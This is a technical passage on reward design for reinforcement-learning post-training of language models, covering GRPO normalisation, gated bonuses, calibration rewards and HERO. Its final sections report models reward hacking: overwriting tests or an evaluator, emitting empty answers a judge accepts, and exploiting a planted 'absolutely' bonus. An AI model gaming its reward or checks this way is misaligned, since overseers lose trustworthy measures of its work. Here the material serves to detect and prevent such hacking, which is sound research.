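In experiments with a plain correctness reward, the division generally makes little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on GSM8K with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The difference between the methods is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO seeds. Wang's results without any bonus are an exception. In a larger evaluation on 140 tasks, dropping the division raised success from 42.9% to 57.9%, though that comparison used only one seed.

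For graded rewards, most of the evidence favours not dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times larger in the first group, but after the division both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In its training runs, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate on a benchmark of general instructions from 48.7% to 52.6%. They found little effect on mathematics, where the reward was 0 or 1.

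They explain that small differences between graded scores are often noise, which dividing by the standard deviation enlarges. *RAGEN-2* (2026) makes the same point formally: with this division, the noise in a prompt's update has a minimum that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

Other results are less favourable to dropping the division. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films and other items that people had suggested in online discussions. They prove that when the reward is the share of people who named an item, the division can amplify one person's vote by a factor equal to the number of people. One run with such a reward diverged, but with a control on response length, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally, and dividing within each group improved its results. In a tool-calling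 experiment with separate rewards for correctness and format, *GDPO* (2026) found that dropping the division left the share of correctly formatted responses at 0%. Bay and Yearick's identity shows that Dr. GRPO also gives less weight to hard prompts.

A compromise is to divide every group by the same number, the standard deviation over the whole batch. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using a different divisor for each prompt can break the convergence guarantee. How much this limits a bonus's effect depends on the other groups in the batch. Suppose half the groups are like the mixed group above and half are like the all-wrong one. The batch's standard deviation is then 0.32, and the bonus produces advantages of ±0.15 in the all-wrong groups. If only one group in ten is mixed, those advantages grow to ±0.33, and with no mixed groups they return to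 ±1. The method therefore limits the bonus least when successes are rare, which is when a designer is most likely to want one.

Another option is to keep the division and discard unanimous groups, as DAPO does. The filter must use only the correctness reward. If it uses the total reward, an all-wrong group counts as mixed as soon as one rollout earns the bonus, and the filter wrongly keeps it. In Wang's experiment, discarding all-wrong groups prevented the collapse but left success about ten points below the run without a bonus, partly because it discarded so much data.

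When a run includes a bonus, dropping the division is the better default, provided the designer checks that the model still learns the behavior the bonus rewards. Without the division, a bonus small enough to be safe may be too small for the model to learn from.

### A bonus that is safe by its form

Some bonuses are safe because of their formula, even when they are large. The best example rewards *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A plain correctness reward gives the model no reason to admit doubt, since a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 with each answer, and use the reward

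correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)²

The average reward is highest when the model states c = p, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². Since p² rises with p, a model that reports its confidence honestly can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

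This reward is safe for some reason other than the size of its penalty, which ranges from 0 to 1 and so can be as large as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. The reward narrowly fails the ordering test because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0.

A logarithmic penalty looks like a natural alternative. It subtracts −ln c from the reward of a right answer and −ln(1 − c) from that of a wrong one, and honest confidence again gives the best score. But the best average reward is now

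p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 1 + ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. In that range, becoming less accurate raises the reward.

| Chance of being right | Best average reward, Brier penalty | Best average reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
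| 70% | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | +0.57 |

In the first row, the logarithmic penalty lets a model earn 0 by writing an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. That is more than an honest attempt earns on average, unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic penalty lacks the guarantee because it has no upper limit, and that bounded penalties can have it. They also warn that earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could earn a perfect score with deliberately wrong answers.

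The Brier penalty is safe only at weights up to 1, where the best average reward never falls as accuracy rises. At a weight of 2, the best average reward at accuracy p is p − 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 0% to 25%.

Even at weight 1, the reward does little to encourage accuracy on hard problems. Raising accuracy from 5% to 6% adds 0.01 to a plain correctness reward but only 0.0011 to p². A run with already sparse rewards may therefore learn more slowly with this bonus.

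Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions couldn't be answered with certainty. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | Calibration error |
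|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, which may be noise. In a similar pair of runs on mathematics, accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.7% with it, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. When the model trained on correctness alone received the same prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.34.

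The proof concerns the average reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undermine this bonus too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division overstates the advantage of overconfident predictions when outcomes are partly random, and that removing it restores calibration. A designer who uses a calibration reward should drop the division, or at least compare stated confidence with accuracy on problems outside the training set. Damani and colleagues' model remained overconfident on unfamiliar datasets, where it sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

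## Making bonuses depend on correctness

However small a bonus is, a wrong answer can still earn it. A designer can prevent this by changing how the bonus combines with the correctness reward. Let s be a response's correctness score, from 0 to 1, f a measure of the behaviour that the bonus rewards, and w the weight of the bonus. There are four common ways to combine them:

- *Weighted sum*: the reward is s + w · f.
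- *Hard gate*: the reward is s + w · f if s reaches a threshold, and s otherwise.
- *Smooth gate*: the reward is s + w · g(s) · f, where g(s) rises gradually from 0 as the answer improves.
- *Separate normalisation*: the trainer computes one advantage from s and another from f, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and adds them with weights 1 and w.

### One group, four results

Suppose a model answers a question by searching documents and earns a bonus of 0.5 for citing a passage. Two of its eight rollouts are fully right, two are half right and four are wrong. Half of each kind cite a passage. The hard gate opens only for a fully right answer. The smooth gate is s times the logistic function of s, which gives 0.73 for a right answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0 for a wrong one. The advantages are:

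| Response | Rollouts | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Smooth gate | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with citation | 1 | +1.81 | +2.02 | +1.85 | +2.01 |
| Right, without | 1 | +0.77 | +1.07 | +1.12 | +1.01 |
| Half right, with citation | 1 | +0.77 | +0.12 | +0.43 | +0.80 |
| Half right, without | 1 | −0.26 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, with citation | 2 | −0.26 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
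| Wrong, without | 2 | −1.29 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −1.40 |

With the weighted sum, a half-right answer with a citation ties with a right answer without one. Both gates put the right answer clearly ahead and treat all wrong answers alike. Separate normalisation breaks the tie but still favours wrong answers that include citations over those that don't.

The methods differ more when all eight answers have the same correctness score and four of them contain a citation:

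| Group | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Smooth gate | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | ±1.00 | 0 | 0 | ±0.50 |
| All right | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±0.50 |

Gating the bonus on correctness removes it from groups where every answer is wrong. The model can't learn to earn the bonus with wrong answers in those groups, but the bonus also can't help it on problems it never solves. If nearly every answer in training is wrong, a gated bonus has almost no effect, and the run needs a warm start or easier problems first.

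When every answer in a group is correct, every answer can earn the bonus, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation still amplifies even tiny differences in the bonus. This is a problem if the bonus encourages a habit that works only on easy problems, such as skipping a check.

With separate normalisation, the trainer applies the weight after the division, so a weight of 0.01 would give advantages of ±0.01 in both groups. The full method then divides all advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, which can partly undo the weighting when few groups are mixed.

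### How much accuracy a gated bonus can cost

A gate also changes how much accuracy the model can profitably give up for the bonus. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem with probability p_long and never earns a bonus for brevity, while short reasoning solves it with probability p_short and always qualifies. Without a gate, short reasoning has the higher average reward when

p_short + w > p_long

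With a gate, the condition is

p_short · (1 + w) > p_long

On a hard problem, long reasoning might succeed 10% of the time and short reasoning 2%. With w = 0.25 and no gate, short reasoning earns 0.27 on average and long reasoning 0.10. With the gate, short reasoning earns only 0.025.

An ungated bonus can make up for losing a fixed number of percentage points of accuracy, but a gated one can make up for losing only a fraction, w/(1 + w), of the model's success rate. That fraction is 9% when the weight w is 0.1, 20% at 0.25 and 50% at 1, so a heavily weighted bonus can still lead to a large loss of accuracy, even with a gate.

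### GDPO and the collapse of reward combinations

Separate normalisation became well known through *GDPO*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026. They argue that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. If two rollouts are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the n − 1 standard deviation). Compared with a rollout that earns neither reward, a rollout that earns both therefore gets the same advantage as one that earns only one. GDPO instead gives ±0.71 for (0, 1) and ±1.41 for (0, 2).

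The researchers count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as better. But distinct values help only if they rank the responses as the designer wants. Two responses with the same weighted sum are equally good under the weights the designer chose. Normalising each reward separately changes the trade-off between rewards, making it depend on how rare each reward is in the group.

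Suppose four of eight rollouts are right and only one, a wrong one, earns the bonus. If correctness and the bonus have equal weights, the wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +2.65 for the bonus, for a total of +1.65. Each right answer gets +1 − 0.38 = +0.62. To keep every right answer ahead of every wrong one in any mixed group, the weight on a yes-or-no bonus must be below 0.66 with groups of eight and below 0.48 with groups of 16.

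In one example, NVIDIA also wrongly claims that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three rollouts that each have a total reward of 1. The first two rollouts earn one reward and the third earns the other, so the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). With equal weights, these add up to zero for each rollout.

### Tool calling

The experiments are more persuasive than the counting argument. In one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per question for 100 steps. A format reward gave 1 point for having the required fields in the right order. A correctness reward from −3 to +3 compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the known answer. These are averages over five runs, in percent:

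| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

GDPO improved both measures. With a 3-billion-parameter model the gains over GRPO were smaller, 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

The 0% result shows a risk of removing the division to control a bonus. The most likely reason is that the correctness reward had a range of six points and the format reward only one. GRPO's division enlarges the format point whenever the tool calls in a group are about equally good. Without the division, the format point stayed small, and training on correctness apparently moved the model away from the format. The result shows that the weights need retuning when the division is removed. It doesn't show that the division is necessary, because the researchers didn't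 try a larger format weight without it.

### A length limit, with and without a gate

In NVIDIA's mathematics experiments, a response earned one point for a right answer and one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training used about 40,000 competition-level problems, 16 rollouts per problem and 500 steps.

The models first learned to shorten their responses. For the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, the length reward had nearly reached its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses got much longer.

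On AIME 2024, that model's accuracy fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. Separate normalisation reduced the damage, but an ungated length reward still lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by almost seven points.

The researchers then tested whether a lower weight on length would preserve accuracy. They varied the weight for the 7-billion-parameter distillation, first with the plain length reward and then with a hard gate that gave that reward only to correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers over 4,000 tokens, both in percent. The untrained model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded 4,000 tokens.

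| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the gate, halving the weight changed very little. The researchers explain that the model will maximise an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight. With GDPO at full weight, the share of answers within the limit rose by 85 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2.3. A length bonus of only 0.027 would have been enough to offset that loss of accuracy, so even a weight of 0.25 was about nine times too large to discourage the model from sacrificing accuracy to meet the limit.

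The gate worked much better. At full weight, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of over-length answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, which would be consistent with the model writing more on problems that needed it. A designer with a strict inference budget might not accept that increase. The gate also made the effect of lowering the weight more predictable, since each reduction increased the share of over-length answers.

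The researchers write that GRPO did not gain meaningful accuracy from the looser limit, but this is true only at full weight. At a weight of 0.25, gated GRPO averaged 70.6% over five mathematics benchmarks and gated GDPO 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for the untrained model. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the gate and a modest weight. Separate normalisation mainly kept more answers within the limit. On average, 13.8% ran over it, compared with 20.2% with GRPO. The paper gives one figure per setting for mathematics, so gaps of a point or less may be noise.

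### Adding a third reward for code

NVIDIA's third task used three rewards for programming problems: the share of tests passed, a length point that the model earned only if all tests passed, and a point for a program that ran without errors, whether or not it passed the tests.

On problems from CodeContests, adding the point for running without errors cut the share of GDPO's programs that crashed or failed to compile from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. The model evidently replaced crashing programs with ones that ran but gave wrong output. On the other three test sets, the share of tests passed fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points under GDPO. Under GRPO, however, adding the point raised the share of tests passed on three of the four sets.

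Whether this is an improvement depends on the application. When a program crashes, users at least know that something is wrong. A designer who values error-free execution only as a sign of correctness gains little by rewarding it even when the program is wrong.

### A search agent under a five-part sum

Verma gives a practitioner's account of replacing a weighted sum with a gate. The 4-billion-parameter model answered factual questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was the answer's F1 overlap with the correct answer, plus a bonus for *grounding* (using words from the retrieved passages), minus penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

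At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 that had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50. These figures were cited earlier as a warning about F1, but F1 was only one of the five reward terms. At step 1,302 the run broke down, with responses so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

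Verma argues that the model learned to collect points for looking like a good agent because those points didn't depend on being right. This is plausible, but several of the book's results don't fit it well.

At step 1,000 the model was making about one search per question, although it had supposedly learned to search a lot. A penalty on tool calls would produce this behavior, and it would lower accuracy on questions that require two or more facts. Verma found elsewhere that letting the agent take four turns raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 points. The fall in accuracy may therefore have come from too large a penalty, in which case a smaller one could have fixed it without a gate.

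Verma also trained a later version of the agent without the gate. It declined and did worse than the gated version, but it didn't collapse, so the missing gate can't fully explain the breakdown. A run that rewarded only F1 did collapse, by about step 600, even though it had no bonuses to exploit.

The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why they differ. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the original run, but the fall may still be real if the same procedure produced both of the earlier figures.

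The ungated comparison remains modest evidence for the gate. It agrees with NVIDIA's results, which are better controlled.

### What a smooth gate is good for

Verma's gate multiplies the sum of the four extra terms by g(s), the function used in the first table, with F1 as the score. Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth because a hard, discontinuous gate would make updates unstable and leave nearly right answers without a gradient. This argument is wrong because training never differentiates through the reward, and a plain reward of 1 or 0 is also discontinuous.

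If correctness is either 0 or 1, a smooth gate is equivalent to a hard gate with a 27% smaller bonus, because it gives 0 for every wrong answer and 0.73 for every right one.

Graded values also help when no answer in a group is fully right but some are half right, because a smooth gate can still use the bonus to distinguish among the half-right answers. A smooth gate also avoids a sudden jump in the reward. With a hard gate at an F1 of 0.8, an answer scoring 0.81 can earn the entire bonus and one scoring 0.79 gets none, although the difference may be a single unimportant word. But the gate is only as good as the score. If a wrong date gets an F1 of 0.67, the gate lets through more than half as much of the bonus as it would for the right date.

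Gates also work poorly for penalties. A wrong response that repeats the same search 20 times scores 0 under Verma's gate, the same as a careful wrong response, so nothing discourages the repetition on problems the model can't solve. And if the penalties on a right answer add up to more than about 1.37, its reward falls below the 0 that a completely wrong answer gets.

Penalties for behaviour that is harmful whether or not the answer is right should therefore stay outside the gate. A designer who wants to penalise something only in right answers can rewrite the penalty as a gated bonus for avoiding it, so that no right answer earns less than 1.

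### Where separate normalisation failed

Verma also tried four versions of a method that normalises the five terms separately, and none did better than the gated sum. The first failed, the second crashed or became unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma says the method differs from NVIDIA's, although its central step, as the book describes it, is the same.

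Reward terms cancel each other's updates only when they are opposed, such as a grounding bonus that favours more searches and a penalty that favours fewer. Terms that rise together reinforce each other, which conflicts with Verma's explanation that the failures occurred because correlation between the terms made their updates cancel out.

Dilution, which Verma also mentions, is a better explanation. If five uncorrelated terms have equal weight after normalisation, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the advantages, and for none of it in a group where every answer is wrong. Doubling the weight on correctness would raise its share to half in a mixed group. Separate normalisation also erases the original size of a penalty, so even in a mixed group, a tiny penalty for a rare malformed call can outweigh correctness.

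These were unfinished runs by one practitioner, so they don't refute NVIDIA's results with two and three rewards, but they do suggest caution when combining more than three.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) used the method without a verifier. They rewarded a model for agreeing with its other rollouts and for being confident in each token. When they added the two rewards before normalising, accuracy was lower and the confidence reward dominated the update by roughly ten to one. Separate normalisation corrected the imbalance but didn't make either reward harder to exploit. The model still degenerated at around step 240 until they added a penalty on the tokens that were reducing its randomness fastest.

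The method also works with continuous scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained models to write image captions, with separate scores for accuracy, coverage and fluency. They report that normalising the scores separately gave better results than ordinary GRPO. They also gated the fluency score, counting it only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption. They argue that a steady penalty for differing from the reference length would have pushed the model toward that length too early and limited its exploration.

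### Ranking wrong answers without letting them win

A gate gives up all information about differences among wrong answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep that information but confine it to a narrow range. Their method, HERO, combines a rule-based verifier with a learned reward model for mathematics:

1. The verifier divides the group's rollouts into right and wrong ones.
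2. HERO rescales the reward model's scores among the wrong rollouts so that they run from −α to +α.
3. It rescales the scores among the right rollouts so that they run from 1 − β to 1 + β.

With α = β = 0.05, three wrong answers with reward-model scores of 2, 5 and 8 get rewards of −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Two right answers with scores of 4 and 9 get 0.95 and 1.05. The right answer with a score of 4 gets a much higher reward than the wrong answer with a score of 8.

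The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the verifier could check reliably. They tested it on four ordinary mathematics benchmarks and on two sets of problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, which GPT-4o graded. These are the average scores:

| Reward | Ordinary problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
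| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

HERO also beat both alternatives with the other training sets and with a second model, though sometimes by only a point or two.

A plain weighted sum of the verifier and reward model scores did about as well as the verifier alone. On one hard-to-check set, sums with three different weights scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the verifier and 73.2% for HERO. Part of the gap between the sums and HERO may come from the scale of the reward model's scores, whose average rose from below 5 to over 30 in one run. If the sums used raw scores, a difference of 10 points between two responses would have outweighed correctness even when the verifier had 90% of the weight.

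Tao and colleagues also measured what a gate would have given up. On the same hard-to-check set, they compared four versions:

| Where the reward model's scores count | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.2 |
| Right answers only | 65.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.4 |
| Both | 73.2 |

Counting the scores only among right answers is equivalent to gating them on correctness. Ranking the wrong answers helped more, but the set has only 250 problems and each figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

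This bonus helped with wrong answers because it measured something close to correctness, and because many of the answers the verifier rejected were probably right. In a test on problems of this kind, the verifier accepted only 68% of the right answers. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of them, but also 46% of the wrong ones. A bonus for tags or brevity gives no information about correctness, so there is no reason to expect it to help in the same way.

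HERO's narrow range gives less protection than it seems to. In an all-wrong group, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which restores the differences between the reward model's scores to full strength however small α is. This is risky because, in training with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, the average score kept rising while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150. HERO showed no such collapse in the 300 steps that the researchers plot for easily checked problems, where the verifier corrected the reward model in every mixed group. The verifier would correct it much less often on a training set with few mixed groups.

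The method also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a common factor, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Ordinary GRPO cancels any such factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Yet Tao and colleagues report that adding the factor raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on the 250 problems. They don't mention omitting the division, and unless they did, the difference is noise. HERO's 12-point lead over the verifier on the same problems is too large to dismiss as noise.

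### Choosing a combination

No experiment compares all of these methods on one task, so the choices below combine the results with the arithmetic.

| Situation | Combination | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus matters only if the answer is right, as with brevity or fewer tool calls | Hard gate, with a weight of about 0.1 to 0.25 | Accuracy on hard problems, since the gated bonus can still offset 9% to 20% of it |
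| Correctness has a reliable graded score | Smooth gate | Half-right answers that collect the bonus without improving |
| The behaviour is harmful even in wrong answers, as with malformed calls or endless repetition | Ungated penalty, without dividing by the standard deviation | Whether the penalty is large enough for the model to learn from |
| Two or three rewards on different scales all have to improve | Separate normalisation, with bonus weights below 0.66 for groups of eight or 0.48 for groups of 16 | Rare bonuses, and all-wrong groups in which only the bonus counts |
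| The reward has four or more terms | Gated sum, after removing any term that isn't needed | The share of the advantage that comes from correctness |
| The verifier rejects many right answers, and a reward model can recognise them | HERO's separate ranges for right and wrong answers | Accuracy on a held-out check while the reward model's score rises |
| Almost every answer is wrong | No gated bonus yet; start with a warm start or easier problems | The share of mixed groups, before adding the bonus |

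## Checking a training run for reward hacking

Gates and small weights don't protect a run from flaws that the designer hasn't noticed. Finding those flaws takes checks before, during and after training. Flaws are easiest to fix before training, when a mistake that can later ruin the whole run takes only minutes to correct.

### Before the run: score hand-written responses

Suppose a mathematics reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.2 for including a box and 0.1 for at least 100 words of working. The designer writes seven responses to one problem, decides how they should rank, and then runs the reward function on them:

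| Response | Intended rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in a box, with working | 1 | 1.3 |
| Right answer with working, no box | 2 | 0.1 |
| Serious attempt with one slip, no box | 3 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer in a box after 100 words of padding | 4 (tied) | 0.3 |
| Three candidates in a box, one of them right | 4 (tied) | 1.2 |
| Empty box | 4 (tied) | 0.2 |
| Empty response | 4 (tied) | 0 |

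The test exposes three faults. The extractor reads only the box, so a correct but untidy answer scores less than an empty box. The program searches the box for the known answer instead of comparing the two, so a list of candidate answers gets almost full marks. Finally, an empty box scores higher than a serious attempt.

The designer should also rank the wrong responses separately, because their order determines the updates on problems the model can't solve. In a group of only these responses, the advantages are −0.45 for the serious attempt, +1.34 for the padded wrong answer, +0.45 for the empty box and −1.34 for the empty response, so training would favour padding followed by a guess. With a tolerant extractor, an exact comparison and bonuses only for right answers, the first two responses earn 1.3 and 1.1 and the rest earn 0.

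For code, one of the test responses should try to overwrite the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which the model could do this. The model learned the hack in two of eight runs without earlier exposure to it.

### During the run: what to log

In the total reward, a rising bonus can mask falling correctness, as it did with Verma's search agent. It is useful to log each part of the reward separately, along with response length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and results on a held-out check.

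The check should also measure the share of groups in which every response has the same correctness score, and the share in which every response has the same total reward. If these shares are 60% and 10%, bonuses alone determine the direction of the update in about half of all groups.

The held-out check is most informative on a sample of training rollouts and on responses to new problems. Either set shows whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers, and the new problems also show whether the model is memorising the training set.

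| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus rises and correctness stays flat | The model earns the bonus without solving more problems | Gate the bonus, or stop dividing by the standard deviation |
| The correctness reward rises and the held-out check stalls or falls | The verifier accepts errors, or the model is memorising | Pause, audit accepted responses, fix the cause and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
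| The correctness reward stays near 0 and most groups are all wrong | The program can't read the answers, or the problems are too hard | Check the extractor and the format, then try easier problems or a warm start |
| The correctness reward nears its maximum and most groups are all right | The problems have become too easy | Replace the prompts, since bonuses now determine most updates |
| Length rises and the held-out check stays flat | Padding or repetition | Read the longest responses |
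| Length drops suddenly and the reward jumps | Empty or very short answers pass the check | Add such answers to the verifier's tests and restart from before the drop |
| The held-out check rises and the correctness reward stays flat | The verifier rejects right answers in new forms | Read the rejected answers and improve normalisation |

These are only starting points for a diagnosis. Verma similarly recommends checking the extractor and the variation within groups when the reward is zero. When reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma recommends checking the individual parts of the reward and the model's behaviour.

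Hacking can also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that trained against a yes-or-no model judge with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted, and this behavior set in within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the model could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts failed and it tried less often, but it later succeeded. By the end, it hacked 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of problems. A suspicious pattern that disappears may therefore come back.

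### A planted bonus

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) planted a flaw in the reward to measure how fast a model learns to exploit it. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on general chat prompts, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They added half a standard deviation to the learned reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows the percentage of rollouts with that word.

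| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

The thinking model exploited the bonus sooner, although it started with fewer examples to learn from. Each step used 512 rollouts, so in the first step the word appeared in about 5 of the thinking model's rollouts and about 15 of the other model's. The researchers don't explain the difference. They report one comparison, which used a learned reward model instead of a verifier, so it is weak evidence that thinking models generally exploit rewards sooner.

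A 40-step pilot of the non-thinking model would have found nothing, yet by step 100 nearly every response contained the word. Most of the rise took place in 30 steps, so a held-out check every 50 steps might not detect it until it was over. Measures that take little compute, such as length and the most common new phrases, can run at every step. A designer can also plant a harmless bonus in a trial run to test whether the monitoring detects it.

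### Why a held-out check is necessary

Moya and colleagues analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts, which is also the average reward, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Over a small step of training it changes by about

(1 − q) · Δp − p · Δq

The first term is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from more errors among them. If the second is larger, correctness falls even as reward rises. For example, if the acceptance rate p goes from 0.60 to 0.62 and the error rate among accepted responses q goes from 0.10 to 0.15, reward rises by two points but correctness falls from 54% to 52.7%.

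They also derive when q grows. Write S_correct, S_error and S_rejected for the average directions in which to move the weights to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The share of errors grows when

(S_error − S_correct) · (S_correct − S_rejected) + q · |S_error − S_correct|² > 0

The first term is positive if the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones are even more typical of accepted errors. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

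In a simulation with 48 possible responses per prompt, correctness improved throughout when the error rate q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. But changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline at 30% start earlier or prevent it, so the starting error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Training data alone can't reveal these errors. Suppose the same verifier is used in two possible worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates and writes the same responses. Any alarm based only on the training data must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no correction based only on that data can guarantee fewer errors without also risking penalizing correct responses.

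This rules out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but some monitors can still be useful. Anyone who sees the model submitting empty answers knows that something is wrong, but only because they know from a source other than the verifier that an empty answer can't be right.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. It limits the difference between the probability of accepted errors in the trained model and in the reference model to at most √(K/2), where K is the average divergence over a whole response. At K = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. But a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to K = 2 over 2,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 100 points and allows any change in that probability.

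A held-out check has to provide information about correctness that the verifier doesn't, so a second verifier that misses the same errors won't help. The check could be a larger test suite, the renaming check that Helff and colleagues used, or human review.

### How many responses to audit

An audit checks a random sample of accepted responses against a more reliable standard. If a share e of accepted responses is wrong, n independent audits all miss the errors with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error at a rate of 2%,

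0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The designer needs 149 audits. Other targets require:

| Chance of finding an error | Error rate 1% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
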